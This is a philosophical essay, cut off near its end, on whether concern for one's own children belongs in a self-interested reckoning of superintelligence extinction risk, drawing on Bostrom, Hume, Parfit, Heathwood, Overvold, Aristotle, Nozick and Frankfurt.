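# Whether concern for one's own children belongs in a self-interested reckoning of extinction risk

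## The question and the distinctions it needs

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Many people who expect companies to build one think it could end disease and ageing, and many of them also think it could kill everyone. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) reports that when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Most writing about that risk treats it as a problem for governments or for humanity at large, but a person may also ask whether superintelligence is a good bet for him or her. Some people answer yes and defend rapid development partly on that ground. Many of them have children, who would die in the same catastrophe. Whether the children's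 deaths belong in the reckoning depends on what self-interest is, which philosophers have long disagreed about.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has put the bet in its plainest numerical form. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the launch of superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette, because people who decline superintelligence still go on dying of age and illness. In his simplest model the average person alive today has 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives an expected 1,400 further years (1 divided by 0.0007). If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. Writing *p* for the probability of the bad outcome, the launch raises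 life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *p* is below about 97%. This figure is a risk threshold: the highest probability of extinction at which a gamble still has positive expected value for the person reckoning. Bostrom goes on to more complicated models, with discount rates and the option of waiting for safer technology, and he does not draw a policy from the 97%.

His calculation averages over everyone now alive. It therefore takes a person-affecting view, which counts only what is good or bad for people who exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. Living children are among those people, so the average already includes them. The self-interested gambler uses the same figures but considers only whether his own result is positive. This excludes the children, and nothing in the arithmetic justifies excluding them.

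### Who counts when a person reasons selfishly

Writers on the subject use the word "selfish" inconsistently. Jones calls his baseline "entirely selfish" because it gives future generations no value. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that "selfish actors who value their own survival" should take riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity, and it too leaves out family. Yet Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, has written that he "selfishly" cares about AI arriving soon enough to benefit his parents and friends as well as himself. Bostrom explicitly considers both an old person's "narrow self-interest" in an early launch and a wider prudential interest that includes the grandchildren.

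A single paper can contain both usages. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), which models how people discount the future under threat of extinction, begins with an individual of "purely selfish preferences" who values only his own consumption. It later takes up the biologist Richard Dawkins's "selfish gene" perspective, in which offspring count, but at a discount because a child carries only half of a parent's genome. This second usage concerns what natural selection favours, which has no direct bearing on what is good for a particular parent.

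Philosophers also disagree about how to classify concern for others. Kant thought that every empirical interest, including an interest in other people, reduces to self-love, as Badhwar notes in *Altruism Versus Self-Interest*. Thomas Nagel does not accept that reduction, but he still classes an interest that a person merely happens to take in someone else as "egoistic". So a father who refuses the gamble out of affection for his daughter acts from self-love according to Kant, from an egoistic interest according to Nagel, and from altruism in economists' vocabulary.

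Narrow self-interest is a person's own good, leaving out the good of everyone else, even those the person loves. Extended self-interest counts the good of loved ones as part of the person's own good. Narrow self-interest excludes a person's children by definition, so people can only dispute whether extended self-interest refers to anything real or is just another name for love.

### Kinds of reason, and theories of well-being

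Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A prudential reason is one a person has because something is good or bad for them. A smoker, for example, has a prudential reason to quit. Moral reasons are harder to define without taking sides, but roughly, they concern what people owe to others, or what they ought to do whether or not it suits them.

Concern for another person is not always moral concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* illustrates the difference with two examples. A man who returns a borrowed book on time because he promised to has a moral motive, but not an altruistic one. If he gives his friend a book because she will enjoy it, his motive is altruistic, and he need not be thinking of duty. Badhwar observes that philosophers of the last two centuries have typically identified moral concern with some form of altruism. Anyone who does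 this will assume that any concern that isn't self-interested is moral, and will overlook the possibility that a parent's concern is neither self-interested nor moral.

Partial concern is greater concern for particular people, such as one's children, than for strangers in equal need. Impartial concern is equal concern for everyone's equal interests. This distinction differs from the one between prudential and moral concern, because partial concern can be moral. A mother who feeds her own child before a stranger's child is acting partially, and most people think she has a moral duty to do so.

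What is good or bad for a parent depends on what well-being is, and three families of theory answer that question differently. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. On their view, an event can make a person's life go better or worse only if it changes how that life feels.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. The more plausible versions count only self-regarding desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism*, a desire for one's own pleasure is clearly self-regarding and a desire for the welfare of others clearly is not, but where to draw the line between them is controversial.

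Objective theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or virtue, are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. Some theorists would also include close relationships.

### Motive and benefit

People who ask whether parental love is selfish usually confuse whether a parent acts from a selfish motive with whether what happens to the child is good or bad for the parent. The classic debate, in eighteenth-century Britain, was almost entirely about motive.

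Bernard Mandeville, a physician and satirist, gave the selfish account in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714). He grants that all mothers naturally love their children, but says this love is a passion, and "all Passions center in Self-Love". His evidence is that the love gives way under pressure. An unmarried servant who dreads disgrace may kill her newborn, yet the same woman, once married, may be as tender to her next child as the fondest mother. He also says that a mother's love is weak at the birth and grows as the child begins to show its sorrows, joys, wants and taste for new things. Women work hard and take great risks for their children, but he sees no merit in this because they please themselves in doing it. *Parental Affection and Self-Interest* (Sheridan 2007) recounts another case, from the second volume of the *Fable*, in which a father living outside society loves and feeds his son,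 knocks him down when the boy provokes him, and then, out of pity, is affectionate with him again.

None of this establishes what Mandeville needs. If a stronger passion can defeat a mother's love, that shows how strong the love is but leaves open whom it is for. Fear of death sometimes gives way to love of a child, and nobody infers that the fear was really concern for the child. The point about the growth of affection doesn't help him either, because it concerns what causes the love, not what the love aims at.

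Francis Hutcheson, one of Mandeville's most persistent critics, compared parents with partners in a trading firm. As Sheridan sets out the argument, the partner at home is glad when the partner abroad makes a profit, because he shares in it. A parent often has no such share when his child flourishes. He is glad because he already wanted the child to be happy, so the desire comes before the common interest and produces it. Sheridan doubts that evidence could settle the dispute, because Mandeville has so many mechanisms available that he could adjust his theory to fit almost any case. That flexibility seems to be a weakness in a theory about how people actually behave.

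In "Of Self-love", an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, David Hume describes a mother who loses her health by constantly nursing a sick child, then "languishes and dies of grief" when the child dies. He asks what interest of her own she could have had in view. If she had wanted only her own ease, the child's death would have given it to her by freeing her from the labour of nursing. She would not have grieved unless she already cared about the child for its own sake, so it doesn't help a defender of the selfish account to reply that she nursed the child to escape grief.

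Hume thinks the same structure is found throughout the passions. Hunger is a desire for food, and the pleasure of eating comes from satisfying that desire. Praise pleases only someone who is already vain. An angry man will knowingly sacrifice his own safety for revenge, and Hume sees no reason to deny that love can lead people to do the same.

A common and quicker argument for universal selfishness is that the mother did what she most wanted to do, so she was serving herself. The encyclopedia's entry on egoism compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades with one who pushes someone else onto it to save himself. Both did what they most wanted, so if that were enough to make an act selfish, they would be equally selfish, and the word would no longer mark any difference between them. The argument also doesn't help defenders of psychological egoism, the doctrine that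 each person's only ultimate aim is her own welfare. They intend it as an empirical claim that observation could in principle refute, but no observation could refute the claim that people do what they want, at least if every intentional action has a desire behind it. The argument's mistake is to infer what a desire is for from whose desire it is. In the encyclopedia's entry on altruism, a parent gives up resources he needs himself so that his young children may prosper long after he is dead. The desire is his, but he won't be alive to get any satisfaction from its fulfilment.

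Where psychological egoism makes a testable claim, the evidence is mostly against it. According to the entry on egoism, Daniel Batson and colleagues studied people who felt strong empathy for someone in need. The experimenters gave some of them an easy way to end their own discomfort without helping, led others to believe that nobody would know what they did, and gave others reason to expect less guilt if they refused. Helping did not fall in any of these conditions. However, the subjects may not have believed that walking away would end their distress, and none of the experiments concerned parents. Elliott Sober and David Wilson argue that natural selection would have favoured a direct desire in parents for their child's good, because a parent who helps only to relieve her own distress will not help when the child's trouble doesn't distress her. This argument is suggestive at best, since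 a weak direct desire could produce less care than strong distress. Gregory Kavka's fallback position, predominant egoism, is that unselfish acts are rare, and that most of them either require little sacrifice and help others a great deal, or benefit friends, relatives or causes dear to the person who acts. Even on this weaker view, what people do for their families is a likely exception to self-interest.

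Even if Hume was right that parents act for their children's sake, a child's fate can still be good or bad for the parent. A motive to help someone and a benefit to oneself can each occur without the other. A man too ill to use his theatre ticket returns it so that somebody else can have the seat. He acts purely for another person, and he gives up nothing. The entry on altruism also describes a woman absorbed in philosophy who sincerely says that she pursues it because the problems are deep and not for her own good. Her life may still go better for it, and she is not the final authority on whether it does. Likewise, a father might find it insulting to hear that he loves his daughter for his own benefit, but his life might still go better because she is alive.

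Hume writes that, through affection, another person's happiness "becomes our own good", and that people then pursue it from both benevolence and self-enjoyment. He may mean only that a child's happiness gives the parent pleasure, or he may mean that it is part of the parent's good whether or not it gives pleasure. He didn't need to choose because he was writing about motives, but the difference matters when judging how bad extinction would be for a parent, since no parent would be left to feel pleasure or grief.

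### Separate death and shared death

The case of Hume's mother cannot settle the question, because she outlives her child. Her grief ruins the rest of her life, which is bad for her on any of the three families of theory. We can remove the grief but keep the child's death by comparing two other cases. In separate death, a parent dies suddenly, without warning or pain, and the children live on. In shared death, the parent dies in the same way and the children die at the same moment, as they would in a sudden extinction. The parent loses the same years in both cases, and feels neither dread beforehand nor grief afterwards. A real extinction would kill everyone else as well, but strangers are left out of this comparison. Any difference in how bad the two cases are for the parent is therefore what the children's deaths add to the self-interested reckoning.

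Let *L* be the years the parent loses and *C* the total years the children lose. Let *k* be the kin weight, which is how much someone counts a year of a relative's life relative to a year of their own. The loss is *L* in separate death and *L* + *kC* in shared death, so the difference is *kC*. Suppose a parent has 40 years left and two children have 70 each. With a kin weight of 0, which is narrow self-interest, the loss is 40 years in either case. With a kin weight of 0.5, the loss is still 40 years in separate death but 110 in shared death.

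Growiec and Prettner reach much the same contrast by a different route. Their purely selfish individual is indifferent between dying alone and dying with the species, because either event ends his consumption at the same point. Once they give people concern for descendants, the two risks differ, because children can survive a parent's private death but not extinction. When descendants count fully and the population is constant, the discount rate includes the risk of extinction but not the risk of private death. They derive one set of results from "intergenerational altruism" and another from the "selfish gene", and the two formulas differ only by an exponent on the birth rate. The mathematics works under either label, so the weight given to kin determines how much the children count but not what kind of reason the parent has to count them.

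Nearly every parent would readily choose to die and have their children survive rather than die with them. There are three possible explanations. First, dying together may be worse for the parent, because the child's good is part of the parent's own. The difference is then prudential, and a gambler who leaves his children out has miscalculated his own interest. Second, the parent may lose exactly as much either way, and the further loss may fall on the children, to whom he has moral obligations. His calculation is then correct, and the objection is that he has no right to act on self-interest alone. Third, the difference may be neither prudential nor moral. He may have reason to want his children to survive because he loves them, even though their deaths would not be worse for him and the reason does not rest on duty. A gambler could then be right that the bet is good for him and still have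 a strong reason, given what he cares about, to turn it down.

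## Whether a child's death can harm a parent who dies at the same moment

The gambler is mistaken about his own interest only if dying with his children is worse for him than dying without them. He loses the same number of years either way, so any extra harm to him would have to come from his children's deaths. The obvious candidate is grief.

### Grief and theories of experience

Epidemiologists have measured how a child's death affects the death rates of surviving parents. Valdimarsdóttir, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *The mother’s risk of premature death after child loss across two centuries*, used a genealogical database of almost the whole Icelandic population to follow parents born between 1800 and 1996. They compared 47,711 parents who lost a child with 126,342 of those parents' siblings, who also had children but lost none. Siblings tend to share a social background, so the comparison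 removes many differences between families that might affect death rates. Before the age of 50, bereaved mothers died at a rate 36% higher than that of their siblings (95% confidence interval 27% to 45%). The excess for bereaved fathers was 4%, which could easily be due to chance.

Excess mortality among young bereaved mothers persisted as child deaths went from common to rare. In the early 1880s, 238 of every 1,000 Icelandic infants died in their first year, compared with about two in 2005–2010. The excess was 35% for mothers born up to 1930 and 64% for those born later, a difference that was not statistically significant. Valdimarsdóttir and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that mothers in poor societies adapt to high infant mortality by investing less emotionally in their children. The low figure for fathers doesn't show that they grieve less, because mortality is a crude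 measure of grief. Fathers under 50 who lost an adult child died at about twice their siblings' rate, though that figure is based on only 44 deaths. The database also lacks causes of death, so some parents' ill health may have contributed to their children's deaths rather than the reverse.

The researchers recalculated their figures without the parents who died on the same day as their child, which are real cases of something close to shared death. This removed 116 parents under 50, and the mothers' excess mortality in the first five years after a loss fell from 52% to 40%. Accidents and dangerous births presumably account for many of these double deaths. It made sense to leave these parents out, because they had so little time to grieve that bereavement could hardly have killed them. If their children's deaths were bad for them, grief can therefore explain little of the harm.

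A hedonist will say that the children's deaths were not bad for the parent at all. This answer rests on what philosophers call the Experience Requirement, which Chris Heathwood (2025) states in *Posthumous Harm*: nothing benefits or harms people unless their experience would have been different without it. Without the children's deaths, shared death would be separate death, in which the parent's experience is the same to the last second. The parent's own death can still be bad for him, because it deprives him of a longer and better life. So a hedonist puts the loss at *L* in both cases and gives relatives a kin weight of zero, at least when counting only the parent's own good.

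Changing the account of pleasure does not alter this result. Derek Parfit's "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best" (1984), an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, describes Preference-Hedonism, the view that an experience is good for someone to the extent that they want it while they are having it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and comfortable, so on this view thinking in torment was better for him. But the only preferences that count are about features of life that a person can detect by introspection. For a parent who dies believing that her children are safe, those features are the same whether or not the children die with her.

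Fred Feldman describes an impure hedonism that does separate the two cases. On this view, only pleasures are good for us, but a pleasure's value depends partly on whether what it is about is true. Suppose a mother often enjoys the thought that her son will live to be old. If he dies with her, the thought was false, and her pleasure in it was worth less than if he had survived. Heathwood notes that this version allows a kind of posthumous harm. But it would be a strange basis for including children in the reckoning, because the size of the loss would depend on how much the parent had enjoyed thinking about their future, and a mother too anxious ever to enjoy such thoughts would lose nothing.

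On an ordinary hedonist view, children's deaths harm a parent only if the parent survives them. If a catastrophe will kill the children anyway, the parent may even be better off dying in it, because he escapes the grief. Dread beforehand does harm parents who feel it, but it comes from living with the risk, and they suffer it whether or not the catastrophe happens. False reassurance would relieve it just as effectively as a real reduction in the danger.

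Many parents will find this result so hard to believe that they would sooner give up hedonism, but the test pair alone does not require them to. Nearly every parent prefers separate death, but hedonism is a theory of what is good for people, not of what they want. A hedonist can therefore accept that parents have this preference and act on it, and deny only that it shows what is good for them.

Better evidence against hedonism comes from cases that are plainly about the victim's own life. Thomas Nagel imagined a man whose friends betray him, and whom people ridicule and despise behind his back while treating him politely to his face. He never finds out, but most people still think he is unfortunate. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people whatever experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people judge that they would be better off having the same experiences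 in the real world. Heathwood counts both cases as powerful counterexamples to the Experience Requirement.

These examples may well refute hedonism, but they don't show that the children belong in the parent's sum. The man in Nagel's example had false friends while he was alive. A mother who dies with her children believed correctly, while she lived, that they were alive and loved her. Dying with them differs from dying without them only in what happens after her death, in years she would not have seen either way. Someone could therefore reject hedonism because of the betrayed man and still hold that *L* is the parent's whole loss.

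### Theories of desire and the exiled parent

If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a short argument leads to the conclusion that shared death is worse for the parent:

1. It is bad for a person when something she wants fails to happen, even if she never learns of it.
2. A parent wants her children to have long and good lives, including the part that comes after her own death.
3. This desire is among those that count towards her own well-being.
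4. The failure of a desire can be bad for her even if the event that defeats it happens at or after the moment she dies.
5. The desire fails in shared death, whereas in separate death it comes true (let us suppose), and the parent's life is otherwise the same.

Few people would deny that parents have such a desire, or that their children's deaths defeat it. Desire theorists generally accept that the parent's ignorance makes no difference, because they count a desire as satisfied when the wanted thing happens, whether or not anyone feels satisfied. The serious disputes are over whether this desire counts towards the parent's own good, and whether its failure can be bad for someone who has died.

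Parfit gives a reason to think that not every desire can count. He imagines meeting a stranger whose disease people believe is fatal, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If every desire counted, the recovery would have made Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. He therefore considers a restricted version, the Success Theory, on which only desires about one's own life count.

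Parfit explains the restriction with the case of an exile who cannot communicate with his children and wants their lives to go well. An avalanche kills one of them, and the exile never hears of it. According to Parfit, a Success Theorist should say that this is not bad for the exile. The exile might protest that his desire is about himself, because he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit replies that this is not really a desire about the exile's own life. He compares it to a "Cambridge change", in which a new statement becomes true of something without the thing itself really changing. For example, when Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, nothing happens to Confucius, though it becomes true of him that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut.

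Parfit then changes the story so that, before his exile, the parent tried to give his children a good education, good habits and psychological strength. He made mistakes, and partly because of them one child becomes unemployable, another has a breakdown and a third becomes a petty thief. Again he never learns of it. This time a Success Theorist should say that his life has gone worse, because one of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent, and he failed. Parfit thinks the same holds if the children's lives go badly only after the parent is dead.

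For most parents, a sudden extinction would be like the avalanche in the story. It would kill their children through no fault of the parents, so on the Success Theory the children's deaths would add nothing to the parents' own loss. A parent who had helped to cause the extinction is closer to the exile whose mistakes ruined his children. If he wanted to be a good father and his own gamble killed his children, he failed at one of the things he cared about most. So even on this restricted theory, the gambler has a self-interested reason to count his children, and he has it more clearly than parents who had no part in the decision.

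The formula *kC*, which makes this loss grow with every year the children lose, fits a desire for their long lives much better than a desire to have been a good parent. A man who has failed as a father has not obviously failed twice as badly because his children had 70 years ahead of them rather than 35. Parfit also does not endorse the Success Theory. He leaves the choice between theories open, and ends the appendix with a mixed view, on which what is good for a person is doing worthwhile things, or experiencing mutual love, while strongly wanting to.

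Other philosophers think that the Success Theory excludes too many desires. In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, a commentary on the appendix, Heathwood objects that a fan's desire for his team to win can be as strong, and as important to his identity, as his desires about his own life. When the team wins, something good seems to have happened in the fan's life, although his desire was about the team. If so, a parent's desire for her children to do well has at least as good a claim to count. But Heathwood also says that there is no accepted solution to the problem of the stranger, and it is hard to see how a theory that counts the fan's desire could exclude a desire about a stranger.

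In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguishes harm to one's own child from harm to a stranger. He argues that to harm someone is to set back one of their interests, and that a person has an interest in whatever they have a stake in. Wanting something, even intensely, does not create a stake. A motorist who knocks down a stranger may make a witness very unhappy, but does not harm the witness. A stake requires a deep and stable want that the person can reasonably hope to fulfil and can influence by their own efforts. Feinberg thinks most football fans have no stake in a match unless they have bet on it. A loving parent's want for their child's wellbeing meets these conditions, and Feinberg asks whether anyone can doubt that maiming a child harms the parent.

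Most people would agree with Feinberg about the maimed child, but partly for reasons that do not apply when parent and child die together. As Feinberg says, an injured child is also a drain on the parent's money, time, energy and emotional stability. If both die at once, none of these burdens arise, and only the parent's concern for the child as an end in itself is left. Feinberg thinks harm to the child also harms the parent in this respect. On his account, a person gains a stake in something by investing in it.

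Parents have put years of work and attention into their children, unlike someone who merely wishes a stranger well. That difference is a more natural dividing line than Parfit's, but it leaves open whether a person can still have interests after she dies.

### Harm at the moment of death and afterwards

The death of a parent and child at the same moment falls between harm that a living person never notices and harm that comes after death. Suppose a mother's children die in another city one second before she does, without her knowing. She is still alive when it happens, so if unnoticed events can harm people, this one can harm her. If the children instead die one second after her, and the dead cannot be harmed, their deaths do not harm her. Yet it is hard to believe that a difference of two seconds, which nobody could detect, determines whether she suffers one of the worst losses a parent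 can suffer or no loss at all.

Parfit gives the reasoning for this thought in his reply to some Success Theorists. They accept that the exile's failure as a parent is bad for him even though he never learns of it, but they disregard the desires of the dead. Parfit argues that the parent's death only ensures that he will never know, and these theorists have already agreed that knowing is irrelevant. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle, who reported a common belief that good and evil can befall a dead man as much as a living man who is unaware of them, and gave the fortunes of the man's children and descendants as one example.

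The main difficulty is that a dead person no longer exists to be harmed. Heathwood traces this objection to Epicurus, who raised it against the idea that death is bad for the one who dies. As Heathwood states the underlying principle, nothing can be bad in itself for a person at a time when that person does not exist. The cause of a harm can still occur when its victim does not exist. For example, a company that dumps toxic waste near a house may harm a child who will be born there two years later.

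Defenders of posthumous harm answer in four ways. Some posit a surrogate that survives the person and can bear the harm. Others hold that harm can occur when nobody exists to suffer it. A third group holds that the event is bad for the person, but not at any particular time. The fourth, and standard, answer is that the harm belongs to the time when the person was alive. George Pitcher defended a version of this answer in 1984. As Hauskeller (2017) explains in a summary of Pitcher's article, the victim is the "ante-mortem person", the one who used to be alive, and not the dead one.

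This need not mean that later events cause earlier ones. If a woman plants an oak that stands for 300 years, it was already true on the day she planted it that it would stand that long, although nobody could have known. Similarly, a mother who spends 20 years preparing her children for adulthood, and then dies with them before they reach it, was working all that time for something that was never going to happen. According to the standard answer, she was worse off during those years than a mother in the same position whose children survived her.

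The comparison with the oak also exposes a weakness. Many things become true of people after they die without affecting how well their lives went, as the example of Confucius shows. A defender of Pitcher has to explain why the mother's case is different, and the natural explanation is that she cared about this outcome and worked for it. That will persuade people who already think desires determine what is good for a person, but it gives others no reason to adopt that view.

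Pitcher started from a less disputed claim, that we can wrong the dead, for instance by breaking a promise we made to them. If we usually wrong people by harming them, this suggests that we can harm the dead too. Heathwood points out that the wrong can be explained in other ways. Someone who buries a man who asked for cremation may wrong him by breaking a promise or violating his rights, without making his life any worse. The argument is even less useful for the test pair, because the children may die by pure accident and nobody needs to have promised the parent anything.

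One could also resist the argument from the two seconds by denying its assumption that the children's deaths would be a large harm to a mother who outlived them by a second. Perhaps the failure of a desire is bad for someone only while they are alive and still have the desire. Then she suffers one second of harm if they die just before her and none if they die just after, so there is no sudden jump to explain. On this view, though, an avalanche that kills the exile's child hardly harms him if he dies the next day, but harms him a great deal if he lives another 30 years without learning of it. That is not absurd, but it fits badly with what he wanted, which was a long life for his child and not the absence of bad news during his own.

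In *Me and My Life*, Shelly Kagan argues that philosophers have confused a person's being well off with that person's life going well. This distinction may explain why people's intuitions conflict here. Kagan's example is a deceived businessman, his version of Nagel's betrayed man. The distinction allows us to say that the businessman was well off, since the deception never affected him, although his life went badly. Applied to the test pair, it suggests that the parent is no worse off in shared death, because nothing more happens to him, but that his life goes worse, because the children he spent much of it raising die with him.

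A selfish gambler then has to decide whether he cares about being well off or about his life having gone well. His children's deaths in a shared catastrophe don't count toward the first, but they may count toward the second, and the fact that he won't be there to mind is no reason to dismiss them. The gamble is usually stated in expected years of life, which makes this choice easy to overlook because a count of years leaves out what he was living for.

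### Whether a parent who dies for a child gives anything up

*Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (Mark Overvold, 1980) presents the best-known objection to counting a parent's desires for her children as part of her own good. It targets the view that what is in a person's interest is whatever they would most want to do if fully informed. For Overvold, a sacrifice is a voluntary act that a person knows will leave them worse off than they could have been. But if the act is voluntary and informed, it is what the person most wants to do, so on this view it is best for them, and nobody could ever sacrifice anything. The economist Amartya Sen had already complained of the "definitional egoism" in such theories, and the philosopher Richard Brandt, who once held the view Overvold attacked, came to accept the criticism.

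Overvold describes a father of modest means who wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons complete their education and lead happy lives. Everyone would say that he gave up his life for his sons, but on the view Overvold attacks, he did what was best for himself.

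To allow for sacrifice, Overvold restricts which desires count toward a person's self-interest. A desire counts only if the thing desired could not be the case at a given time unless the person existed at that time. A father's desire to watch his daughter graduate counts, because he can't watch if he doesn't exist, but his desire that she graduate does not, because she could do so without him. Overvold reasons that outcomes that can occur whether or not a person exists seem irrelevant to that person's self-interest, though he accepts that they can affect it indirectly, by making the person happy or miserable.

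Under this restriction, the two test cases no longer differ. The parent's desires to see his children grow up and to know their families fail in both cases, since he dies in both. Only his desire that they live to old age distinguishes the cases, and Overvold excludes it. Nor can the children's deaths harm him indirectly by making him miserable, because he dies at once. Overvold rejects hedonism, partly because he thinks that knowledge and achievement can be good for people apart from the pleasure they bring, but on both his theory and the hedonist's, the parent loses *L* in either case.

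In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) argues that desire theorists never needed the restriction. He counts the desires that are fulfilled and frustrated over the whole of each possible life, weighted by their strength, and holds that the life with the better balance is better for the person. Overvold's opponents instead rank lives by which one the person now prefers. The father who kills himself prefers the short life in which his sons go to college. But in the long life he would have had thousands of other desires, most of them fulfilled, and would in time have got over his guilt about the college. The long life can therefore be much better for him even though he prefers the short one, so he makes a real sacrifice even if his desires for his sons count in full.

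Heathwood argues that a well-informed person could prefer a life that she knows would satisfy her own desires less. In his example, an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two options. In the first, she lives in luxury and enjoys it while everyone else is miserable, and she does not mind their misery. In the second, everyone else flourishes while she toils and hates it, and she has no desire for them to flourish. She can see that the first would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses the second because she is benevolent.

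Heathwood is less willing to call an act a sacrifice when the person does not give up a long future. He imagines Alice, who wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night but decides to help at a soup kitchen. She has given something up if dancing would have given her many new desires and satisfied them. But if she would have spent the whole evening at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is not clear that she has, though Heathwood thinks we can still admire her.

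In both cases of the test pair, the parent has the same desires up to the same moment, and none afterward. The only desires that turn out differently are those about what becomes of the children. By his method, on an unrestricted theory, shared death is worse for the parent by exactly the weight of those desires, provided that events at or after death can count. So Overvold's objection does not show that the children must be left out of a self-interested reckoning.

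It does limit how much they can count for. Suppose the parent with 40 years left can save his two children, who have 70 years each, by dying in their place. If he dies, he loses *L*. If he lives, his own good falls by *kC*, where *k* now stands only for the part of the kin weight that belongs to his own good, and also by *G*, the harm that grief does to the rest of his life. Dying for them leaves him worse off only if

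*L* > *kC* + *G*.

Even without grief, *k* must be below 40/140, or about 0.29. If *k* were 0.5, the children's deaths would harm him by the equivalent of 70 years and his own death by only 40, so dying would leave him 30 years better off.

Heathwood would accept part of this. He says that if someone would feel so guilty after refusing to help that helping leaves them better off, then helping is not literally a sacrifice. The same could be true of a parent who would be devastated by grief. But most people think that a father who dies to save his children makes an enormous sacrifice, without first asking how badly he would have taken their deaths. A defender of extended self-interest can reject that judgement or keep *k* small. If *k* is small, a father who gives a year of his children's lives the same weight in his decisions as a year of his own is acting mostly on some other kind of concern,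 and self-interest accounts for at most about 0.29 of the weight he gives their year.

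## Whether love or family life makes a child's good part of the parent's own

Some philosophers think that a parent's good includes the child's because the two are so closely connected. On this view, a child's death can be a loss to a parent who never grieves, and the loss does not come from a frustrated desire. If they are right, a gambler who leaves his children out of his self-interested reckoning has miscalculated, even if theories that base a person's good on experience or desire give him no reason to include them. These philosophers disagree about what the connection is. Aristotle thinks it is that the parent made the child, Robert Nozick and Harry Frankfurt think it is love, and David Brink thinks it is the influence people have on each other's minds.

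### The child as another self

In Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that parents love their children as part of themselves. He calls a child another self, "other because separate". He is explaining why parents love their children more than their children love them, and one of his reasons is that a product belongs to its producer, as a tooth or a hair belongs to a person, more than the producer belongs to the product.

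Millgram (1987), in *Aristotle on Making Other Selves*, finds two conditions behind the phrase. The parent must have caused the child to exist, and the two must share the same being, which they do because both are human. Millgram takes Aristotle's explanation of the parent's affection from the next book of the *Ethics*. Aristotle argues there that everyone loves their own being, and that people exist by living and acting. What they make is in a way themselves in action, so they are fond of it. This is also true of a potter and his pots, but a child, unlike a pot, is the same kind of being as her maker, so her parent can care about her in the way he cares about himself.

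Aristotle's view bears on the test pair only if a child is her parent's own being, continuing in someone else. Then some of the parent survives a separate death and nothing survives a shared one, so shared death is worse for him. But Aristotle's argument explains why parents love their children, and a father can love his daughter as himself without gaining or losing whenever she does. The comparison with a tooth doesn't show that her gains and losses are also his. A tooth has no good of its own, so when a man loses one, only he can be worse off. When his daughter dies, the main loss is hers, and a further argument is needed to show that it is also his.

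Millgram's interpretation offers a way to include adoptive parents, whom Aristotle's emphasis on making might also seem to leave out. He thinks that for Aristotle, friends make each other too, because over the years each becomes partly responsible for the other's character. An adoptive mother is responsible in the same way for who her child becomes.

*Our Children, Our Selves*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, defends a modern version of the idea by comparing parental love with self-love. Neither depends on the merits of the person loved, and both usually last for life, which would make sense if a child were a kind of second self. But the essay notes that parents feel surges of affection for their children and worry about losing them, while hardly anyone feels that way about himself. Even if the two attitudes matched perfectly, that would show only how parents regard their children's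 good, not whether that good is partly their own.

Nozick comes closer to an answer in "Love's Bond", a chapter of *The Examined Life* (1989). He says that when something bad happens to someone you love, something bad also happens to you, whereas when it happens to a friend, you feel sad for her. Romantic partners go further and want to form a "we", which he regards as a new entity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005), they pool their well-being and some of their rights to make decisions alone. Heaton and Roige Mas (2014), in *The Metaphysics of Love*, add that each partner gains a new identity and keeps the old one in altered form. Nozick says that children form part of a parent's "wider identity", though he does not describe parents and children as a couple of this kind.

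One of his examples is a person who finds something interesting to read and leaves it for their partner, who would enjoy it more. It is enough for the "we" that one of them reads it. A father could think about the future in the same way. If he dies and his children live, the family will still see the next century, but it won't if they all die together.

The answer depends on what Nozick means by saying that something bad happens to you when it happens to someone you love. If he means that you suffer grief, the two test cases are equally bad for the parent. If he means that the loved one's good is literally part of your own, shared death is worse. He offers this as a description of what love is like, and it offers little to persuade someone who doubts that the parent loses anything further.

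Nozick's remarks about decisions are more awkward for the gambler. Suppose a man says he wants superintelligence for himself and his grown-up children because they are a "we". If they have pooled their well-being as Nozick's couples do, they have also pooled some of their authority to choose, so he should not accept the gamble without asking them.

### Identification and influence

Harry G. Frankfurt thought identification was one of four features any love must have. Someone who loves takes the beloved's interests as his own, and so benefits or suffers according to how those interests fare. A 2020 review of Frankfurt's book *The Reasons of Love* quotes him as saying of the lover that the beloved's interests "are not actually other than his at all". He thought parents came closer to this identification than anyone except people who love themselves, because a child begins inside its parents'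 bodies and they go on experiencing it as part of them.

If the children's interests are the parent's own, their deaths are a loss to him on top of his own death, even if he feels nothing. Frankfurt (2000) says in *Some Mysteries of Love* that love has less to do with feelings or opinions than with the structure of a person's will.

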